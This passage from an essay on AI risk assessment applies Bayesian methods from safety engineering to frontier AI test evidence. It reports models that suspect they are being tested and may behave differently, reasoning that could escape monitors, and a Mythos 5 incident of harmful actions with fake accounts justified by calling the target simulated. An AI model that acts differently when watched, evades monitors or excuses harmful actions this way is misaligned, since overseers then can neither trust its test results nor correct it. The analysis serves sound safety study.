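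The later review, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's mistaken account of its surroundings. The same error defeated both the model's judgement and a barrier meant to be separate from it. Anthropic's wider search for incidents had a similar dependence, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged.

A monitor from another company would remove some shared causes but perhaps not this one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, with similar results in models from other providers.

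Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on the model writing it down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an example from the same research. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested could solve only six-minute problems. Further progress of this kind would simultaneously weaken all monitors that rely on written reasoning, whoever built them.

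### Suspicion of being tested

A model may behave differently when it classifies its situation as a likely test. If so, that classification is a shared cause of many test results, and a hundred good results may provide little more evidence than one.

UK AISI presents its findings from pre-release tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within months from near zero to almost the level of American models.

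Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, which would show up in one test in ten if the model didn't suspect it was being tested. The model then passes 50 tests, but it suspects it is being tested 96% of the time.

| Effect of suspicion on behaviour | Probability of the tendency after 50 good results |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Hides the tendency completely | 0.083 |
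| Either of these, with equal probability | 0.044 |

In the second row, the tendency could have appeared in only two of the 50 tests on average, so the tests barely change the analyst's opinion. The effect of suspicion matters far more here than the number of tests.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

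It is not obvious whether a model's suspicion that a situation is fake makes it look better or worse than it would be in real use. In Anthropic's simulations of the break-ins, the models took severely harmful actions only when their written reasoning treated something about the situation as fake, so suspicion could make a model look worse. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a problem.

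The model's stated suspicion may also be an excuse. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88% at one decision point, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped the model from publishing its package by the original route. If the model chooses an action first and then finds a reason for it, an arrow from belief to action in a Bayesian network points the wrong way.

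XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in these simulations, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or more awareness of being tested. A Bayesian network could give each explanation a probability, but more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

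### Evidence from earlier models

A shutdown valve may stay in service for decades, so last year's tests still apply to it. Frontier models are replaced faster, and by November 2026, when cheema was writing about Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5 was two versions old. An analyst can discount old evidence by multiplying its counts by a weight between 0 and 1 before using them as a prior. With weight *w*, a record of *r* failures in *n* runs gives the prior Beta(*wr*, *w*(*n* − *r*)).

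Anthropic's simulated break-ins show how much the weight can matter. The share of runs with a severely harmful action was 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Suppose the analyst has 100 runs of the earlier model at its measured rate and 20 runs of the next one, of which 16 are harmful for Mythos 5 and seven for Mythos 5.1.

| Weight on the earlier model's 100 runs | Estimate for Mythos 5 | Estimate for Mythos 5.1 |
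|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Rate Anthropic measured | 0.82 | 0.33 |

An analyst who gave earlier evidence full weight would have greatly underestimated the danger from Mythos 5 and then overestimated the danger from its successor. Discounting that evidence heavily gives better estimates in both cases, but leaves the analyst relying on 20 runs.

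The hierarchical analysis used for drilling rigs could help set the prior's weight, since it measures how much members of a group differ. The four models listed before Mythos 5 had rates between 21% and 39%. If Anthropic ran each model 150 times, that spread would justify a prior worth about 35 runs, and the estimate for Mythos 5 would again be 0.46. With all eight models included, the rates range from 12% to 82% and the prior is worth only about four runs. An analyst who relies on a few similar generations can therefore be too confident about the next one.

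Results about a model's behaviour lose much of their value when a new model arrives, so they need a larger discount than a record of how often staff misconfigure a test, which may stay useful until the procedures change. Evidence is also needed during a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose during development.

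### How far the comparison with engineering holds

Safety engineers have long worked with thin data and doubtful expert judgement. Six teams could not agree on the accident frequencies of one ammonia plant, and the hazard analysis for the Deepwater Horizon left out the design limits of its blowout preventer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, and Jackson and colleagues contrast frontier AI with industries whose failure modes can be clearly specified. This contrast overstates how well engineers understand the risks in those industries.

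Frontier AI failures also have human and organisational causes. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of exercises that rewarded the model for stopping at legitimate obstacles. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. In a Risk OMT network, this decision would belong in the management layer, above the factors closer to the work.

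Attackers are a harder problem because they can look for the weakest safeguard. Suppose there are three ways to misuse a model, and safeguards stop 99% of attempts by two of them and 80% by the third. If attackers choose at random, about 7% of attempts succeed, but once they learn which route is weakest, 20% do. An engineer studying gas leaks can rely more on past failure rates, because leaks do not change in response to safeguards.

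Unlisted failures are also more likely in a system that people can use for almost anything. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had no test using a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

A crew may also react to being assessed, by following procedures more carefully while an inspector is watching. But a relief valve opens at about the same pressure in a test as in an emergency, so a plant always has some barriers whose test results carry over to real emergencies. AI developers have such barriers too, including the block on internet access that was missing in all four of Anthropic's incidents. An engineer can test that block without running a model.
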